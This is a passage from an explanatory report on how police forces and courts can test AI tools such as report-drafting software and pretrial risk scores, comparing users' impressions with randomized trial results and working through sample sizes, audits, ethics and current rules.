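Developers in METR's second trial told the researchers that they were withholding tasks, which the timings could not have shown. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much work the old way.

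A hospital that looked only at the logs for DAX at UCLA would have cancelled a product that doctors said made their work less draining.

Users also notice errors, such as Form One's wrong names in Lafayette and the reversed account of threats in Australia. Manchester's trial measured only time, in minutes, so a false statement in a report could not have affected the result unless somebody spent time correcting it.

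Some effects develop too slowly to show up in a trial that lasts a few weeks. Several of the people Abou Khamis and colleagues interviewed had seen interns who seemed to lack basic concepts, and suspected that AI was doing the tasks beginners used to learn from. Fourteen interviews cannot show that this is common or that AI is the cause, but a three-month trial comparing experienced staff could not have detected such a problem.

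### How much weight for professional judgment?

Some practitioners would go further and say that their judgment should count as evidence in its own right, not only as a check on someone else's experiment. A sergeant with 20 years of service has seen thousands of reports, while the Manchester trial covered 755. She knows her own district, and a trial's result is an average from someone else's. She signs the report and answers for it in court, so it seems wrong to force a tool on her, or take one away, because of a result from another city. Trials are also slow, and the vendor may have replaced the product by the time a result appears.

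These are good reasons to listen to her, but she is not a good judge of everything. In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it is trustworthy only where events follow regular patterns and the expert has been able to learn them from feedback. Drafting a police report gives an officer plenty of feedback on whether the software misheard a name but none on how long the same report would have taken by hand, so 20 years of writing reports do not help with that question. The developers in METR's study knew their projects well and still got the direction of the effect wrong, and Kent's professional analysts predicted crime less accurately than the software did.

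Professionals also disagree. In Hertfordshire, an officer with dyslexia found ADA a great help, while experienced writers found it slowed them down. Both may be right about themselves, but a force that gives weight to professional judgment still has to decide whose judgment should count more. If it went by seniority, it would favor the experienced writers and lose a benefit for the people who needed it most.

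It is reasonable to trust practitioners on what they can observe without knowing what would have happened otherwise, such as errors, strain, and whether colleagues use the tool as planned. One confirmed false statement in a draft proves, without a control group, that the tool can produce one. One report finished quickly is much weaker evidence that the tool saves time, since the report might have been quick to write anyway. Practitioners are still poor judges of how often errors occur.

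The argument from responsibility still holds despite this reply. An officer who must swear to a report has grounds to refuse a draft she does not trust, whatever the average saving. Her responsibility is a reason to let her decide, but it does not make her estimate of the saving any more accurate.

### The cases side by side

Several of these gaps probably have more than one cause, and the table lists the likeliest.

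| Case | What users said | What researchers, auditors or records showed | Likeliest cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft One, Fort Collins | 82% less time writing reports | Department averages of 8 minutes with the tool and 23 without, or 65% less | Guesses about the time reports used to take |
| Draft One, Manchester | 48% of users believed it saved time | About 2% less time per report (20% less to 20% more) | Expectation, since officers without the tool thought much the same |
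| ADA, Hertfordshire | Most said it made statements quicker | 18.5 minutes longer per incident, without random assignment | Uncounted correcting, and real savings for weaker writers only |
| PredPol, Plainfield | A sergeant praised "our successes" | Fewer than 1 in 200 predictions matched a crime | A memorable success that the vendor chose to quote |
| Prediction maps, Shreveport | Officers credited the patrols more than the maps | 16 fewer crimes per district (121 fewer to 89 more) | Patrols not carried out as planned, and too few districts |
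| HunchLab, Philadelphia | Many officers said it missed what they knew | Property crime 31% lower with marked cars (73% lower to 78% higher) | Memorable misses, and a trial that did not test officers' own choices |
| ShotSpotter, New York | Police said it gets officers to shootings faster | Police confirmed 8% to 20% of alerts, and reached alerts sooner than calls about gunfire | Different questions, about speed and about false alarms |
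| AI scribe (DAX), UCLA | Less strain and exhaustion | 1.7% less time on notes (9.4% less to 5.9% more) | Different questions, with some expectation possible |
| AI coding tools, early 2025 | 20% less time | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) | Expectation and uncounted checking |
| AI coding agents, from August 2025 | Many refused to work without them | 18% less time for returning developers (38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for recruits (15% less to 9% more) | Developers kept the most suitable tasks out of the trial |

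## How a high-stakes institution can test an AI system it is deploying

A police force can prevent many disagreements between users' accounts and the records by planning how it hands out licences for an AI tool. Westmere, a hypothetical force with 160 patrol officers in eight districts, is about to buy a tool that drafts reports from body-camera audio, at $720 per officer a year. The vendor advertises large time savings, and the officers who saw a demonstration are delighted. After a year, the chief will have to decide whether to renew the contract.

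### Turning the claim into a number

"Saves officers time" is too vague to test. Westmere needs an outcome, such as the minutes between opening a report and submitting it, and a smallest worthwhile effect, meaning the smallest saving that justifies the price. If each officer writes 72 reports a year and an officer's time is worth a dollar a minute, the tool has to save ten minutes per report, by the same calculation as for Manchester.

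The chief also writes down in advance that she will cancel the tool, even if it saves time, if it doubles the share of reports containing a statement the footage contradicts. If she set this limit after seeing a large time saving, she might find reasons to excuse the errors.

British police and government officials reached similar advice at a November 2025 workshop, described in *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues. The brief recommends that forces define success before deployment and give more weight to errors that could do more harm. One participant pointed out that a transcript could be 80% accurate and miss only "ums and ahs", while one that was 95% accurate could get a confession wrong. The brief also warns against treating time savings as proof of success, because officers who accept drafts without reading them also finish sooner.

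Westmere then publishes its plan of analysis, as Washington's researchers did for body cameras, and rehearses it on last year's records. An analyst splits the officers into two imaginary groups at random and compares their times. Nobody had the tool, so the true difference is zero, and the width of the confidence interval shows how small a difference the real trial could detect. The rehearsal has to include reports that officers left open overnight, because such reports made Manchester's main analysis very imprecise. If the interval is hours wide, Westmere can switch to a logarithmic scale before the trial starts, so that the results can't influence the choice.

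### Drawing lots for the licences

Westmere could randomize by report. This would be the most precise design, because each officer would serve as her own comparison. But contamination would be likely, as in Rialto, and the force would have to train all 160 officers before learning anything. Randomizing whole districts would limit contamination but leave only eight units to compare.

The chief therefore randomizes officers within each district, drawing lots to choose the half who receive licences in January. The other half receive theirs in May. She treats January as practice and counts the reports written from February to April. Some contamination may remain and make the tool's effect look smaller than it is. If Westmere could train only 40 officers at a time, it could use four waves and analyze the results with the stepped-wedge model described for Louisville.

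### How many reports the trial needs

Manchester's plan called for 351 reports per group to detect a ten-minute saving. The standard formula gives nearly the same answer:

reports per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *standard deviation*² ÷ *saving*² = 2 × 7.84 × 47² ÷ 10² ≈ 346

The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence level and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. The formula treats every report as independent, although each officer in Manchester wrote roughly nine of them.

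The **intraclass correlation** measures how much this matters. It is the share of the variation in report times that comes from differences between officers. If it were 1, each officer would take the same time over every report, and the analyst would learn no more from nine of an officer's reports than from one. If it were 0, knowing who wrote a report would not help predict how long it took.

Suppose it is 0.1 in Westmere. The total variance is 47², or about 2,209, so differences between officers account for 221 of it. That means officers' usual times have a standard deviation of about 15 minutes. The number of reports has to grow by a factor of

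1 + (*reports per officer* − 1) × *intraclass correlation* = 1 + (9 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.8

Westmere therefore needs about 632 reports per group instead of 351, or 71 officers instead of 39. If Manchester's intraclass correlation was also near 0.1, its 755 reports were too few to detect a ten-minute saving reliably, even if report times had varied as little as the researchers expected.

Running the trial for longer helps less than one might hope, as the table shows.

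| Reports per officer | Time needed to write them | Multiplier | Reports per group | Officers per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 to 7 weeks | 1.8 | 632 | 71 |
| 18 | 3 months | 2.7 | 948 | 53 |
| 36 | 6 months | 4.5 | 1,580 | 44 |
| 72 | 1 year | 8.1 | 2,843 | 40 |

Making the trial eight times as long reduces the number of officers needed by less than half. However long it runs, the trial needs at least 36 officers per group (351 × 0.1 = 35.1, rounded up), because extra reports don't average out the differences between officers. Tarnwick, the 80-officer department from the opening example, would need to run its trial for about a year.

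The same formula shows why Westmere should not randomize districts. Twenty officers writing nine reports each produce 180 reports per district. Even if only 2% of the variation came from differences between districts, the multiplier would be 1 + 179 × 0.02, or about 4.6, and the trial would need nine districts in each group, but Westmere has only eight in total.

With 80 officers per group and 18 reports each, Westmere will have 1,440 reports per group. It needs 948, so it will still have enough if some officers transfer or take sick leave. But a trial large enough to distinguish a ten-minute saving from no saving may not be large enough to distinguish ten minutes from six. Westmere's 95% interval will extend five to six minutes on either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 12 minutes, the interval will run from about 6 to 18, which would show that the tool saves time but not that it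 pays for itself. The chief should decide in advance what she will do in that case, such as asking the vendor for a lower price or delaying the second wave by another three months.

### Records, blind readers and complaints

The force's systems already log report times, overtime and how often sergeants send reports back. Westmere has to know what each record counts. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025), a field trial of a model that picked people to contact about mental health care, measured both new arrests and new jail bookings. The results differed, possibly because many bookings were for missed court dates, which made bookings a noisier measure. Arrest records also included people whom the police ordered to appear in court but did not jail.

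Reviewers should check the reports for accuracy against the footage, because reading the report alone is not enough. The Federation of American Scientists describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected prewritten reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the problems, including a false statement that the suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text, so trained officers might do better.

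For a blinded review, Westmere draws reports at random from both groups and asks reviewers from another force to compare each one with its footage. If 8% of ordinary reports contain a statement the footage contradicts, detecting a doubling to 16% with 80% power takes about 255 reports per group. At half an hour each, reviewing all 510 takes about 255 hours. The review is the most expensive part of the trial, but Westmere needs it to apply the chief's cancellation rule.

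Westmere keeps officers' opinions in a separate file and does not use them to estimate minutes saved. It asks officers in both groups how tiring their paperwork is, what they do with a draft and what has gone wrong. When an officer reports a dangerous error, such as a draft that attributes one person's words to another, the force checks all the other drafts from calls where two people spoke at once to see how common the error is. If the average saving is zero, the officers' accounts may explain why.

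Westmere should not rely on officers alone to evaluate the tool. Participants in the British workshop worried that evaluators might sabotage a tool to protect their jobs, and wanted prosecutors, defense lawyers and independent researchers involved too. Even small mistakes matter to prosecutors. A memo from the King County prosecutor's office in Washington state described an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. If an officer swears that such a report is accurate, defense lawyers can bring that up every time the officer testifies.

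### After everyone has the tool

The comparison ends in May, when the waiting group receives its licences, but the software and the way people use it will go on changing. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a study of judges in Virginia who changed their sentencing when they first received a risk assessment tool and later relied on it less. A trial covering only the first months would have overstated the tool's lasting influence.

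One remedy is for Westmere's software to pick a tenth of reports at random, when the officer opens them, for her to write without the tool. This would produce about 1,150 unaided reports a year. Because each officer writes both kinds, the yearly estimate of time saved would have a margin of error of about three minutes. The workshop also recommends regular unaided work, to keep officers' skills from fading. If their skills do fade, the unaided reports will take longer and the tool will seem to save more time than it did at first. Westmere can check for this by comparing the unaided times with those of the waiting group in the original trial.

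Comparing a few dozen reports with footage each month would catch a sudden rise in errors. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Boulder's police tried monthly audits of this kind, and it also suggests inserting false statements into drafts to see whether officers catch them. Axon's product includes deliberate errors, but they may be too unlike a language model's mistakes to test whether officers would catch real ones.

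### When the tool advises a judge

Software that advises on a decision is harder to evaluate than a report-writing tool. Someone can check a report against a recording, but a decision determines which outcomes anyone can later observe. Courts in dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores that predict whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime if released before trial. The scores are based on age and eight factors from the person's criminal history, and exclude race and gender. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

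The case for giving judges risk scores rests on evidence that judges predict misconduct poorly. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, describes research in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. An accurate score could help a judge who makes that mistake, but that depends on how the judge uses it, which past data cannot show.

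Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the score on real hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. If the number was even, the court printed the score for the judge, and if it was odd, the judge decided without it. Only the clerk knew the next number, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The judge chose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which is a deposit the person must make to be released.

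An early analysis covered 1,891 people from the trial's first year. The table counts new crimes in the following 12 months.

| Decision and what followed | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

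A judge can mistakenly release someone who then commits a crime, or demand bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. The first two rows show how often he made the first mistake. Nobody can see how often he made the second, because the person never got the chance to stay out of trouble. Statisticians call this the **selective labels problem**. As a result, the total number of mistakes in either column is unknown.

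The difference between the columns is still measurable, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show. Case numbers effectively split people at random, so both groups should contain the same share who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases more of those people when he has the score, he must be demanding bail from fewer of them by the same amount. Therefore

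change in mistakes = (*change in released people who offend*) − (*change in released people who do not*)

With the score, the judge released about 1.1 percentage points fewer people who offended and 0.7 points more who did not, so his error rate was a little under two points lower. The 95% interval for this difference, calculated from the counts, runs from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and adjusting for people's characteristics, also found no significant improvement. The argument depends on the score affecting people's later conduct only through the judge's decision. That is probably close to true, although the defense lawyers also saw the score and could have told their clients.

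The researchers also examined how the score would have done on its own. In the cases that the judge decided without it, the score recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge demanded it only 25% of the time. The judge had demanded bail from some people for whom the score recommended release, so how they would have behaved if released without bail is unknown. The researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for these people, and even allowing for that range, following the score would have produced significantly more needless bail decisions. If needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, the judge alone does better than the score. The score did not do better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, a 2024 language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

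### Decisions changed, outcomes did not

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which reported the final results in January 2024, found that the score influenced decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the court had the score and 58% when it did not. But 28% of people committed a new crime in the group with the score and 27% in the group without. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The early analysis covered about 40% of the cases, so the full trial had roughly 4,700. With that many cases, the confidence interval for the difference in new crimes runs from about 2 percentage points fewer to 4 more with the score.

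The researchers offer two tentative explanations. First, the score did a poor job of separating risky people from safe ones, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Second, bail may have made little difference to how people behaved. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If advice changed the decision for 6% of arrested people, spread evenly, it would change the conduct of about three in every 1,000. No trial of a few thousand cases could detect that, and the county could have estimated the 5% before it bought any score. An institution should ask whether the decision affects the outcome before it asks whether software improves the decision.

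A related trial covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decide from paper files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges released people without cash bail in about 18% of cases when they lacked the score and 24% when they had it. The paper also explains why a risk score is not advice. Suppose one person has a 60% chance of a new arrest with or without cash bail, while another has a 30% chance without it and 10% with it. A risk score ranks the first person higher, but cash bail lowers only the second person's risk. The paper proposes scores that estimate the outcome of each possible decision and account for the harm of detaining people who would have behaved if released.

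### Which design fits which situation

| Situation | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The force cannot supply everyone at once | Draw lots for the first licences, as Washington did with cameras | Shows nothing about effects after the wait ends |
| Everyone must have the tool by a set date | Randomize the starting order in several waves, as Louisville and UW Health did | Results are fragile if only a few groups take part |
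| The harm is rare | Audit a random sample for errors that could lead to the harm, and pool several forces | An error does not always cause harm |
| Nobody can withhold the tool | Randomize extra training or encouragement, or compare a new version with the old one | Measures only the added training or the newer version |
| The vendor updates the model often | Keep a random tenth of the work unaided and audit monthly | Misses small changes |
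| The tool advises on a decision | Randomize by case whether the decision-maker sees the advice, as Dane County did | Lessons from cases with advice may carry over to the others |

Forces have to pool their reports when the harm is rare. Suppose one report in 10,000 leads to a wrongful charge, and a force wants to know whether the tool doubles that rate. It would need about 235,000 reports in each group. Westmere writes 11,520 reports a year, so it would need about 40 years to complete the trial alone. Forty forces of its size could complete it together in about a year.

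Encouragement designs also need large samples. If extra training raises the share of officers using the tool from 40% to 70% and average report time falls by three minutes, the tool saves each added user ten minutes per report (3 ÷ 0.3). This relies on the same assumption as the UCLA scribe calculation. Because only three officers in ten change their behavior, the trial needs about eleven times as many reports as one that gives the tool to one group and not the other.

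For frequent updates, a force could use its unaided tenth to run a monitor like the one in the Wisconsin hospital trial.

### Making people wait for something useful

Officers who like the tool will object that Westmere is withholding it from half of them. If it saves 20 minutes a report, making 80 officers wait four months loses 640 hours of their time, though the city also saves the price of their licences for those months. If it saves no time, finding that out saves the city $115,200 a year. Westmere could not train everyone in January anyway, and a lottery is at least as fair as giving the first licences to the officers who push hardest for them.

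The objection is stronger when the tool might save a life, as with gunshot detection. Doctors face the same problem in drug trials, and they randomize only while the evidence leaves real doubt about which treatment is better. A police force can adopt that rule and have an outsider review the results on a set date halfway through, with the power to stop the trial for clear benefit or clear harm. It should also choose a strict threshold for stopping, because checking the data twice makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance.

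Refusals to work without AI spoiled METR's second trial. They are the best reason to run a trial before the rollout, when people asked to wait for the system don't have to give up anything they already have.

### Results that arrive too late

Dane County is a discouraging example because it gave up its comparison group four years before its trial's final results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the court would print the score for every eligible person from January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports the disappointing findings and still describes the score as a tool in use. Continued use may be defensible, since the trial found no harm.

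Part of the delay was unavoidable because researchers followed people for two years. Westmere can measure report times and factual errors within weeks, so its trial can finish before the next contract. Some findings also stay relevant longer than others. An error rate may be obsolete after the next update, but the finding that bail deters few people would matter just as much for a better score.

An institution can also use data from an old controlled trial to test new software. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran Llama 3 on cases from years earlier and calculated bounds on how well it would have performed. A court could do the same with this year's models, at almost no cost, before using any of them to advise on a real defendant. The bounds are widest where the software and the judges disagree, so a promising model would still need a new controlled trial.

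### Forces without analysts

A department with 20 officers is too small to run Westmere's trial alone, but eight such departments could run it together with 160 officers. Each could randomly choose half its officers to use the system, follow the same written plan and send its records to one university for analysis, so no department would need a statistician. The university would compare officers within each department, so differences between departments would not bias the results.

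A small force can also check 50 signed reports against footage on its own. If it finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, because a rough upper limit is three divided by the number checked. That limit is too high to approve the tool for felony arrests, but it may be low enough to keep using it for minor thefts while other forces gather evidence.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that the federal government should do much of this testing, because more than 18,000 agencies would otherwise each repeat it. In a 2026 memo, it asks the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, to develop test methods, assess every new product and major update, and publish the results. Central testing can establish a product's error rate on standard recordings, but each agency would still have to measure how much time the product saves, because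 that depends on call types, paperwork and how carefully officers check its output.

### People who never agreed to take part

A patient can refuse an AI scribe and still see the doctor, but a suspect or a driver at the roadside usually can't refuse the tools police use. In *Police Technology Experiments*, the law professor Joh (2025) argues that adopting an unproven surveillance tool is already an experiment on human subjects, often without a clear hypothesis or serious evaluation, and with none of the safeguards that researchers must observe. Departments also tend to run these experiments in poor communities of color, and Joh thinks some should never have happened.

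A randomized trial partly answers this criticism because it exposes fewer people to the untested tool than an immediate rollout would, and it can reveal harm that would otherwise go unnoticed. But it doesn't make a dangerous tool acceptable. If a police force has good reason to expect wrongful arrests, it should test the software on old recordings, where mistakes can't lead to arrests.

Individual consent is often unworkable. Ogbonna and colleagues note that a distressed victim may be unable to consent freely, and that people must be able to withdraw consent later. They suggest that police forces may need another legal basis and should tell people when AI is handling their words. They also recommend starting with less sensitive crimes, such as shoplifting, before moving to sexual offenses. Westmere should follow this advice and submit its plan to an independent ethics board, as the Dane County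 researchers did at Harvard. It should also hold a public meeting before the lottery, while residents can still stop the trial. If some people are allowed to decline the tool, the analysis must keep their cases in their randomly assigned groups, or the groups will no longer be comparable.

### What rules and proposals require

The closest thing the United States has to a legal requirement for evidence that AI works is a 2025 memo to federal agencies from OMB, the White House budget office. It covers "high-impact AI", meaning systems that could significantly affect the public. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies must test these systems before deployment, monitor them, keep them under human oversight and publish any waivers. Agencies had 365 days to document compliance. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst,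 2026) traces the memo and its Biden-era predecessor to the same decade of advocacy, so the basic idea has survived a change of government. But pre-deployment testing need not include a comparison group, and the memo does not bind city police.

Local rules lag further behind, as Stateline reported in June in *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026). The June 2026 version of the FBI's security policy for criminal justice data has no rule on generative AI, according to Handlogten's *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?* (2026). Bill sponsors in New Jersey want to learn how police use the technology before deciding on limits, Janoski reported in November in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (2026). Later in November, prosecutors and defense lawyers testified to New York legislators about possible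 safeguards, according to *Police use of AI in New York* (2026).

Britain is building a National Centre for AI in Policing (PoliceAI) as part of a major expansion of the technology. Under the workshop's 20 recommendations, it would set benchmarks, build shared test datasets and publish timelines for continuous evaluation. Forces would also compare AI output with human performance, but the recommendations don't include a randomized comparison. PoliceAI could add one cheaply by randomly choosing which forces get the technology first, since a national rollout will reach some before others.

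Utah and California have passed laws on AI-written police reports. Both require a disclaimer on the report, and Utah's also requires the author to certify that they checked it for accuracy. As the Federation of American Scientists describes them, neither law requires a department to show that the tool saves time or that its reports are as accurate as handwritten ones. California also requires agencies to keep the AI's first draft and a record of every later change. A department there can compare the draft and the signed report with the footage to count how many false statements the software introduced and how many the officer removed.
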